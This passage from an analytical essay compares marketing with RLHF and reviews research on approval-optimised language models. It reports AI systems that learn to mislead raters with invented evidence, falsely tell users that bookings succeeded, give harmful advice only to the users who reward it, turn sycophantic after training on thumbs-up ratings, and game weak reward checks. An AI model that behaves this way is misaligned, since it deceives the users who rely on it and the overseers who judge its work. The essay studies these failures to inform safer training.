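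When training went on too long, the reward model's scores kept rising while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues chose a version from before this happened, using a second reward model trained on different data, as well as a small number of human preference labels. Those checks can catch bad writing, but a fluent ad that makes a false claim could pass both.

In a ten-week test in early 2024, they randomly gave about half of 34,849 US advertisers AdLlama and the rest the improved imitation model. AdLlama raised advertisers' click rates by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their ads.

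The researchers measured clicks, views, ads and variations, but not whether the ads were true. They trained on clicks, which they call a proxy for purchases, because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. Advertisers had to approve each text before it ran, and US law requires them to have evidence for factual claims, so some may have rejected false suggestions. The advertisers' greater use of AdLlama's suggestions shows that they liked the texts, but not whether they checked that the texts were true.

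### Simulated buyers, voters and users

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) checked two small open models of this kind, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, by comparing their text with the facts they were given. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. Their instructions were to be appealing but stay faithful to the source.

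For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, each chose one. El and Zou then trained the model in one of two ways. The first method trained it to imitate the message the majority preferred. This is best-of-two selection, which shifts the distribution of messages by at most 0.19 nats of KL divergence. The second method also trained the model to predict what the simulated people thought of both messages.

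GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new items for each task. The table gives the share with each problem.

| Problem | Model | Before training | Imitating winners | Also predicting comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Unsupported numbers in speeches | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
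| Unsupported numbers in posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The paper's abstract gives relative increases, which sound much larger than the absolute ones. Its "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is Llama's change from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches in a thousand. Its 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is Qwen's change from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from 17 posts to 49.

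The abstract also pairs some harms with gains from different training runs. The 6.3% increase in sales comes from the Llama model that imitated winners, while the 14.0% rise in deception comes from the one that also predicted comments. The sales were also simulated, and the 6.3% means that simulated buyers chose the trained model's pitch over the original model's 56.3% of the time.

With about a thousand messages per test, the increases in misrepresentation could easily be due to chance. Qwen's pitches barely became more popular after training, winning at most 50.5% of comparisons, so they provide little evidence about a trade-off between sales and honesty. The increase in unsupported numbers in Qwen's posts is much too large to be due to chance.

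El and Zou call these numbers disinformation, but they only checked whether a message contained a figure that wasn't in the source. One post raised a bombing's reported death toll from 78 to 80, which is clearly an error. But the check would also flag a correct figure that the model remembered from elsewhere, and it would miss any false statement without a number.

For Llama, the share of posts with unsupported numbers fell instead, by up to 29%, while the posts became more popular, winning about 52–53% of comparisons. Before training, Llama had added far more of these numbers than Qwen, and perhaps they didn't appeal to this audience. In the earlier formula, the correlation *r* between appeal and accuracy seems to have had different signs for the two models, even though they were doing the same task.

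The results also depended on the audience. The first simulated audience had biographies based on fictional characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populist language still increased on average, by 18% and 19% in relative terms. Unsupported numbers in campaign speeches didn't change on average, and messages encouraging unsafe behavior became slightly less common.

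El and Zou showed 38 participants sales pitches from Llama before and after training to see whether real people would agree with the simulated ones. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This is weaker evidence than 925 independent choices would be, because the same people judged the same 49 products. The participants also saw only the pitches and didn't buy anything, so they couldn't discover that a claim was false. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know more and punish fabrication.

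They also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which rejected the campaign speeches but accepted the sales pitches and social media posts. US advertising law does roughly the opposite, requiring sellers but not candidates to have evidence for their claims.

### Raters who couldn't check the answer

A rater in RLHF is supposed to judge a whole answer more carefully than someone choosing between two ads. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this care prevents misleading answers. They trained some small models, now long out of date, to answer questions about long stories and argue for their answers, and others to write programs. People then judged the models' output from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

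| Task | Source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Users' votes comparing chatbots | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions | Judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were barely more correct in any of the three cases, so the extra approval came almost entirely from people's mistakes. People judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so the mistakes weren't due to less effort. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead, the answers improved, and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

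Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models had scored answers to the story questions without seeing the stories. The model writing the answers saw only the beginning of each story, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could raise its score only by making its answers sound correct. When they repeated the training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

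Chandna and colleagues then reran the version based on chatbot votes with a newer model, the full stories and some smaller corrections. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't rerun the other two versions or repeat the tests on people. They also found cut-off text in about a third of the programming task's problems, but would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect there.

Wen's team replied to the critique in a version posted online, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that real raters don't have time to check long documents, so a reward model without access to the story is realistic, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts.

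The first argument is reasonable. A judge who can't see the story, like someone buying a supplement, has to go by how convincing the claim is. But a company would rarely choose to train a model on questions that neither the model nor the judge can answer. Researchers could separate the two problems by giving the full story to the model but not to the judge. Neither team did this, though it is the more important case for AI systems that know more than their overseers.

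### Users who reward bad advice

Unlike paid raters, who usually judge answers to someone else's question, a chatbot's users judge answers about their own lives. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied the possible effects of training on such users' ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used language models to simulate users who discussed personal problems, asked for help with bookings, wanted advice on risky decisions or talked about politics. Some of these simulated users rated harmful answers highly. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

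Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere. Within a few rounds of training, it was endorsing drug use and violence, and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. A user who receives a false confirmation rates the model while still happy with it, long before discovering the problem on the day of the trip.

In one experiment, 2% of the users rewarded harmful answers. The model learned to give harmful advice to those users and normal advice to the other 98%. It could tell the two groups apart because it had notes about each user's character, which are an unusually strong clue. In other experiments, where half of the users rewarded harmful answers, the model could also learn to identify those users by subtler differences in what they wrote, though sometimes less reliably.

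An average can hide a problem like this. If a company read 50 randomly chosen conversations, there would be a 36% chance that none involved the 2% of users who were susceptible. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem too. When that few users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original model.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped giving false confirmations and began discouraging people from booking. A company would find that change harder to notice.

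The experiment shows that a model can learn to give harmful answers even if only a small minority of users reward them, provided it can recognize those users. It can't show how many real people reward such answers, because the researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users. The harm from the fundraising emails also fell mainly on a minority, the few frequent donors who gave most of the money, but the senders didn't need to know who those donors were.

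### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model much more sycophantic, which was clear by that Sunday. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse. It hasn't published an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

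Before the release, a small number of users tried the new model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. The test measured thumbs-up ratings, choices between answers and how much people used ChatGPT. Results from OpenAI's automated tests were also generally good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' ratings than to the testers' impressions and released the model.

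The A/B test couldn't be an independent check on the new reward, because it measured much the same thing. If users give better ratings to a model that agrees with them, both the training and the test will favor agreement. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a release over bad behavior even when A/B test results are good.

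This is the clearest case of approval training going wrong in a widely used product, but OpenAI published no figures for how much less accurate the answers became. The table compares this case with the experiments.

| Work | Signal | Judge | Gain | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Clicks on past ads | Facebook users | Click rate up 6.7% | Not measured |
| El and Zou, Qwen's posts | Choice between two posts | Simulated users | Won up to 57.5% of comparisons | Unsupported numbers in up to 4.8% of posts, from 1.7% |
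| El and Zou, Llama's posts | Choice between two posts | Simulated users | Won up to 52.8% of comparisons | Unsupported numbers in as few as 5.5% of posts, from 7.8% |
| Wen and colleagues, questions | Votes comparing chatbots | Reward model without the story | Approval up 9.4 points | Almost none |
| Chandna and colleagues, same task | Votes comparing chatbots | Reward model with the story | Higher reward | Correct answers up from 49% to 72% |
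| Williams and colleagues, bookings | Thumbs up or down | Simulated users | Higher satisfaction | More false confirmations |
| OpenAI | Thumbs up or down, among other rewards | ChatGPT users | Good A/B test results | Not published |

Accuracy improved most when the judge had the stories, which contained the information needed to check the answer. The newer model and other corrections may have contributed, but accuracy stayed close to chance when Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and removed the stories.

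### Sycophancy in 2026

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) challenge the common view, supported by OpenAI's account, that sycophancy comes from training on people's preferences. They tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Developers first train a model on a large amount of text, then have it imitate good answers, then train it on preferences between answers. Three tests measured how often the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions and protected users' self-image when giving advice.

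Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Across all nine, the published scores imply an average increase of 0.3 points. Learning to imitate good answers had a much larger effect on the test of personal advice, raising the three models' scores by 27 to 35 points. One model's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% after a final stage of training that used answers a program can check rather than people's approval.

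These results suggest that preference training probably didn't cause most of the sycophancy in these models. But human approval could have affected them before preference training. OpenAI says that the answers its models learn to imitate come from people or existing models, and other developers' examples may include answers from chatbots already trained to please. People also decide which examples are good. Preference training could still have a larger effect when a company uses thumbs-up ratings from its own users, as OpenAI did.

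Friendliness may be part of the problem. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 paper in *Nature* titled "Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy".

An easy remedy is to tell the model to behave differently. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested this by giving GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and then repeatedly challenging its answers to factual questions. With no special instructions, the model was accurate 59.6% of the time. Instructions to put accuracy above agreement raised this to 81.9%, while instructions to agree and validate as much as possible lowered it to 8.7%.

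Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned nearly 400 people to use one of the versions, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails they had written. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They didn't rate the highly sycophantic version significantly better than the ordinary one. The quality of their finished emails didn't differ significantly between versions.

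A company that chose between these versions by user satisfaction would therefore probably reject the most accurate one, and might be unable to tell the ordinary one from the one that almost always gave in. But the accuracy figures come from factual questions, while the ratings come from conversations about opinions and emails. People may have disliked being contradicted on matters of judgment, and might have been more grateful for a correction that saved them from a serious mistake.

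Sycophancy is also hard to measure because the result depends on how the tester challenges the model. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which asking "are you sure?" made ten models change 46% of their answers on average. Phrasing the challenge as a question instead of a statement can change the result substantially. Many tests also rely on an AI judge that nobody has compared with human opinion.

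A remedy for sycophancy can also go too far. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model trained not to give in may also ignore good reasons to change its answer. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and users correct all 20 mistakes but also wrongly dispute 10 of the right answers. A model that never changes its answers ends with 80 right, while one that always gives in ends with 90. A test that included only challenges to right answers would still give the first model the better score.

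## Where marketing and AI training differ

A publisher that picks headlines by clicks never learns whether readers found them accurate. A company that trains a chatbot can pay people to check whether its answers are accurate, and can inspect the model before the public uses it. Marketing may therefore suggest more drift from accuracy than AI developers need to accept. But training also tries far more variations than a campaign does, and it changes a system that goes on to answer new questions. In those respects, the marketing precedent may understate the risk.

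### Raters with time, expertise and tools

Asking people about quality doesn't ensure that they notice errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They told language models to answer in different styles and hid those instructions from crowdworkers. The crowdworkers marked any errors they found and were supposed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked some of the answers themselves.

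| Style of answer | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so cautious and authoritative answers may not differ in accuracy. But chance can't explain the gap between the 2.2% error rate the crowdworkers reported and the 24.6% the researchers found.

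Other crowdworkers scored the answers' overall quality, and their scores had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. By the earlier formula, the highest-scored of four answers would be about 0.7 standard deviations more assertive than average. The effect on ordinary answers is probably smaller, because the instructions made the styles unusually different. Judging by their pay, the crowdworkers who looked for errors were also rushed, spending less than three minutes on each pair of answers.

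More time and expertise can change ratings a great deal. In the standard evaluation for a yearly machine translation conference, raters spent a median of 34 seconds on each passage and marked 0.65 errors. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional translators rate some of the same English-to-Russian translations without time pressure. The translators took 6.3 minutes and marked 4.66 errors per passage.

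The translators also used a new scheme for classifying errors, but the scheme explains little of the difference. In-house evaluators who used the standard scheme and took about two and a half minutes marked 3.34 errors. The conference's scores for these passages didn't distinguish between seven of the eight translation systems, while the translators' scores sorted the eight into seven levels. Training can't reward the better translation if the raters can't tell which one it is. But there was no answer key, so some of the extra errors may have been matters of taste.

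*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found a similar gap for emotional support. Crowdworkers agreed only weakly with trained experts (a median of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement) and saw more empathy in the messages than the experts did. Training an AI on the crowdworkers' ratings could therefore reward messages that only sound caring.

Using an AI model as the judge doesn't remove the problem, because somebody still has to decide whose opinions it should match. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), one AI judge's scores for 1,600 summaries had a correlation of 0.55 with three experts' ratings but 0.04 with five crowdworkers' ratings. The paper warns against concluding that crowdworkers are bad raters, because the experts also had a second round in which they saw each other's ratings.

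AI tools can also help human raters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online raters whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The raters were right 75.1% of the time on average, compared with 87.7% for an AI fact-checker that could search the web. The researchers then combined the two, using the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and the majority verdict of several people otherwise. This combination was right 91.3% of the time when those people were given the AI's search results and quotations.

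On sentences the AI was unsure about, showing raters its evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when its verdict was right, and did not lower their accuracy when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict tended to repeat its mistakes. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, their accuracy without help had risen to 82.7% and the evidence no longer made a significant difference.

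Companies can get good raters, but they have to pay for them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends flagging unusually fast work and setting pay so that careful raters don't lose money. Users who tap a thumbs-up during a chat get no pay, training or tools, and usually no second opinion. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for users' feedback has produced misleading models in practice, but call feedback from hired annotators "importantly different". Marketing is a better precedent for training on users' feedback than for training on the judgments of well-equipped professionals.

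This evidence is limited because nobody had optimized the translations or the Gemini sentences to win these raters' approval. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters earned twice as much for a correct verdict on a story question as for an incorrect one, yet they still accepted more wrong answers from the model after its training. A developer who measures raters' accuracy only before training may therefore overestimate their accuracy afterward.

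### Answers a program can check

Campaigns have no program that can score the truth of a slogan, but AI developers can automatically check answers to some tasks, including math and code. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, these checks need almost no resources, always give the same answer the same score, and can be exploited in fewer ways than a learned reward model. The guide says to make a task checkable whenever possible, but concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way.

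Developers can also build preference data from such checks. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert gives the example of asking a model twice to describe the ocean, once with an instruction to write only in lowercase and once without. A program can check which answer follows the instruction and mark it as preferred, without asking anyone's opinion.

Many useful answers are partly checkable, so developers want to combine both kinds of reward. The usual way is to add them together, which lets a popular wrong answer win. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and raters' preference, on a scale from 0 to 1, counts double:

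correct but dull answer = 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4

wrong but appealing answer = 0 + 2 × 0.9 = 1.8

In *G3PO*, Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) rank answers by correctness first and use preference only to order answers that are equally correct. A correct but dull answer therefore ranks above an appealing but incorrect one. An editor who discards every false headline before testing the rest for clicks does much the same thing. The paper reports consistent improvements over standard methods.

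*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that training worked best when the rewards combined checklist scores, an overall score and checks by a program. But the comparison used a test of instruction-following, where programs can check many of the instructions, so it doesn't show that the combination makes essays or advice more truthful.

Checklists, which researchers call rubrics, are a popular way to make open-ended work easier to check, but they have limits. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 do 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Practicing attorneys either scored the work against expert-written rubrics or picked the better of two pieces. The comparisons' average correlation with the intended order of quality was 0.91, while the rubric scores' was 0.15, and scoring with rubrics took more than twice as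 long. The study tested judgments of overall quality, though, and a rubric may still be better for getting a rater to look for an invented court case.

An automatic check also prevents errors only in what it tests. Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing the two easiest tests in a programming task. Although a program ran the tests, people accepted more wrong code after the training. Rewarding full correctness worked much better. Marketing is much too pessimistic a precedent for math, code and other tasks with thorough checks. It is still relevant to the explanation that accompanies a correct answer, because a check on the final number doesn't cover the explanation.

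### What developers want and what they can inspect

A campaign that raises money with a false deadline has achieved its goal, but a chatbot company usually loses something when an answer is false, because customers who rely on the answer may complain or leave. OpenAI's 2022 instructions for rating answers from InstructGPT, an early use of RLHF, included truthfulness as a criterion alongside helpfulness and harmlessness.

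Outsiders can't easily tell how much that intention affects the finished model. According to Lambert, companies rarely publish their instructions to raters, and outsiders can't check most of the path from written goals to training data to a model's behavior. The sycophantic GPT-4o update gives reason to doubt that the effect is large, since OpenAI released it because users rated it well, despite its testers' misgivings. Developers have mixed motives, as do newspapers, which want both accuracy and clicks. Fundraising emails are therefore too pessimistic a comparison, but YouTube may not be, since it added trained evaluators after finding that false videos could satisfy viewers.

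A campaign's ads are easier to check before release than a chatbot's answers. A lawyer can read every ad before it runs, but an auditor testing a chatbot sees only a sample of what it might write. If one answer in a thousand contains a dangerous falsehood, an auditor who checks 3,000 random answers has a 5% chance of finding none. If the chatbot then gives a million answers a day, about a thousand of them would contain such a falsehood.

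Automated fact-checkers make much larger audits affordable, which is an advantage, but tests find only the problems somebody thought to look for. OpenAI's release tests, for example, didn't cover sycophancy.

### More candidates and lasting changes

A campaign can only select a falsehood that its staff wrote. Suppose one in every thousand headlines or AI answers contains an especially convincing falsehood. A batch of four headlines has a 0.4% chance of including one. Reinforcement learning can apply as much selection pressure as choosing the best of 60,000 answers, and a batch that size would almost certainly include many.

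The same search also finds rare good answers, such as an unusually clear and correct explanation, so more selection magnifies the effect of whatever the raters prefer. If they prefer accurate answers, marketing is too pessimistic a guide to AI training, because its tests are too weak to gain much accuracy. If they prefer convincing falsehoods, marketing is too optimistic, and experience testing four headlines may not reveal the problem at all.

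The results of training also last longer. A campaign can drop a misleading ad, which mostly ends the damage unless copywriters imitate it. Training changes the model, so a habit that raters reward on one subject could appear on another. If they reward a confident tone in answers about medieval history, which few of them can check, the model might use the same tone in answers about drug doses.

There is little evidence on how far such habits spread, and it is mixed. In the *Science* study of political chatbots, open models apparently picked up a habit of accuracy from the conversations they imitated. Williams and colleagues' model, however, learned to mislead only the users who rewarded it. The comparison with marketing is probably too reassuring on this point, if only because an ad can't do anything its author didn't put in it.

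### A judge that never gets tired of a trick

Audiences can learn to discount a tactic, but a reward model gives the phrase "studies show" the same score the thousandth time as the first, unless developers retrain it.

Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains that phrase, the phrase adds one point to the score, and β, the strength of the penalty on change, is 1. One round of training multiplies the odds of the phrase by e, or about 2.7. If each round starts from the previous round's model and uses the same reward model, ten rounds multiply the odds by about 22,000, and the phrase appears in 69% of answers. If raters grow wary and the bonus halves each round, ten rounds multiply the odds by only 7.4, and the phrase appears in about seven answers in 10,000.

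A penalty for moving away from the original model, rather than the latest one, would stop the growth after the first round even if the judge stayed the same. But such a penalty didn't stop AdLlama's ads from getting worse when training went on too long.

Developers can also restore the wariness by collecting new ratings. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as a process that developers repeat, with people rating the updated model's answers each time. The Google DeepMind raters became more accurate with practice, so people who see a model's habits often enough may learn to spot them. The comparison with marketing understates the risk of training against an old reward model, but less so if experienced raters keep updating that model.

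### Missing corrections and missing intent

Voters bring party loyalties to a political ad and also hear from the other side, which may be why campaigns change so few votes in general elections. Someone rating an answer about an unfamiliar disease may have no prior opinion and hear no opposing argument, and they won't find out whether the advice worked. Even the person who asked may rate the answer before learning whether it worked, as when Williams and colleagues' simulated users thanked the chatbot for a booking it hadn't made.

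Casper and colleagues describe a robot hand that developers trained to grasp an object, using ratings from people who watched on a flat screen. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked the same to the raters as reaching it. A single attempt to pick up the object would have exposed the mistake, but the ratings didn't depend on one.

Prior opinions and opposing arguments don't always help raters judge accurately. A prior opinion protects people from some falsehoods but also leads them to reward answers they agree with. When Jain and colleagues showed raters two AI-written arguments for opposite verdicts, the raters were no more accurate than people without help. For unfamiliar subjects, comparing AI training to political advertising therefore makes the risk look too small. Vitamin ads are a closer comparison, because their buyers also can't tell whether a claim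 is true.

Another difference is that a marketer asked to write a false promise to match donations knows what they are doing, and may refuse, warn a colleague or worry about a lawsuit. RLHF may involve no such person. After Wen and colleagues trained models this way, the models backed wrong answers about stories with selective or invented evidence and wrote code that was harder to read, though nobody had asked them to. The model had seen too little of the stories to quote real evidence for most answers, which makes the invented evidence less surprising but doesn't show that anyone intended it.

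Conscience or fear can stop a marketer from lying, but that check is missing when training produces a falsehood that nobody chose. This makes marketing too comforting a precedent. On the other hand, a company has less reason to defend a falsehood it didn't choose. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update within days, whereas Trump's campaign made its donation terms harder to find as complaints rose.

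### The best arguments on each side

Casper and colleagues give the strongest argument for the analogy. They separate problems that better methods could solve within RLHF from those they consider fundamental. They classify raters' carelessness as solvable, but consider it a fundamental problem that "humans can be misled", because a model that learns from approval can always exploit the difference between a good answer and a highly rated one. They cite a study in which people with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in AI-written summaries. They also expect companies to move towards free feedback from users to cut costs.

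The case against the comparison starts with the fact that AI training can include a measure of truth, which clicks, donations and votes lack. Lambert argues that people can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. The best evidence is from Chandna and colleagues, who found that training on people's general preferences between chatbots made answers much more accurate once the model and the reward model could both see the full stories.

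A formula shows where the two sides disagree. If training keeps the answers that raters approve of, then:

odds that a kept answer is true = original odds × (share of true answers approved / share of false answers approved)

Human approval can improve accuracy even when raters make mistakes. If half of a model's answers are true, and raters approve 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones, then 75% of the approved answers are true.

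If training makes the model's false answers so convincing that raters approve 95% of them, then from the same starting odds only 49% of the kept answers are true, and selection has begun to reduce accuracy. The outcome depends on whether raters can still tell true answers from false ones after the model has adapted to its raters. Casper and colleagues give good reasons to expect trouble on questions that people can't check even with plenty of time. The case against the analogy is stronger for questions that a rater can settle by reading a story or running a program.

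### Proof before an answer

Developers could build a version of the substantiation rule for advertisers into a chatbot's training and into the finished product. The AI fact-checker in Jain and colleagues' study already does most of the work:

1. It splits a sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web and picks out quotations that bear on each claim.
3. It judges whether the evidence supports the claim, and repeats the process 50 times to see how often it reaches the same verdict.

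A chatbot could then leave out any claim that failed, or say plainly that it was guessing. The required confidence could depend on the stakes, as it does in the FTC's policy. If a wrong drug dose does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, the chatbot should be at least 95% sure before stating a dose, by the earlier formula. It might need to be only 50% sure of a film's release year.

Requiring advertisers to have evidence for a claim before making it, as the Pfizer rule does, is different from rewarding claims that turn out to be true. Suppose a chatbot has a hunch that is 60% likely to be true. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, guessing earns 0.6 points on average and admitting ignorance earns none, so training encourages guessing. A reward based on the Pfizer rule would give a lucky guess nothing, but the chatbot would also withhold some true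 and useful things for which it couldn't find a source.

Evidence has to support the claim it is cited for, and ordinary users are poor judges of whether it does. *Search Arena* by Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared chatbots that search the web. In a sample of roughly 800 conversations, an AI model checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. Users favored answers with more supporting citations (a coefficient of 0.285), but they favored answers with more irrelevant citations almost as much (0.273). All else being equal, an answer with one standard deviation more of either kind of citation has about a 57% chance of winning. These are correlations, so users may have liked something else about those answers. Still, a company that trained on such votes could end up with a chatbot that cites real pages that don't support its claims.

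Experts who can open the sources seem to judge citations differently. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *SciArena*, where researchers vote between AI answers to scientific questions. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analyzed 12,249 of these comparisons in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. An extra standard deviation of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while citing a wider range of sources raised it by 1.8 points. In a smaller set of comparisons, experts also penalized answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

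AI judges that saw only the text of the answers differed from the researchers, and from one another, in which answers they chose. The best AI judge that Zhao and colleagues tested agreed with researchers' votes only 65.1% of the time. Newer models may do better, but they would still need access to the evidence to judge it.

Even a fact-checker working in good faith would sometimes fail. If it judges 87.7% of claims correctly and its mistakes are independent, it has only a 35% chance of judging every claim correctly in an answer with eight claims. The chatbot could also escape the duty by being vague, much as advertisers use untestable boasts, or by citing only the true facts that favor one side. To catch that, someone would have to judge the answer's overall impression, as the FTC does with ads.

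A legal duty would also have to allow for chatbots answering questions that nobody foresaw, whereas advertisers choose their claims in advance. It would probably make more sense to require companies to show that their checking works than to demand evidence for every sentence.

### The differences and their direction

| Difference | Marketing as a guide | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Raters judge quality and can have time, expertise and tools | Too gloomy if companies pay for them | Popov and colleagues and Jain and colleagues found large gains, but Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers trusted assertive errors |
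| Developers partly want accuracy | Slightly too gloomy | Instructions to raters mention truth, but outsiders can't see how much it counts |
| Programs can check some answers | Much too gloomy for those answers | Training on full correctness improved answers, while two easy tests weren't enough |
| Developers can audit a model before release | Slightly too gloomy | Audits are cheap, but OpenAI's missed sycophancy |
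| Training searches far more candidates | Too comforting if raters favor falsehoods, too gloomy if they favor accuracy | Reinforcement learning can select as strongly as best-of-60,000 |
| What a model learns can affect new situations | Probably too comforting | Little direct evidence |
| A fixed reward model doesn't grow wary | Too comforting unless developers collect new ratings | AdLlama's scores rose while its ads got worse |
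| Raters may lack a prior view, an opposing message or later experience | Too comforting on unfamiliar subjects | The robot hand that only appeared to reach its object |
| Nobody has to intend a falsehood | Too comforting | Wen and colleagues' models invented evidence without instructions to do so |
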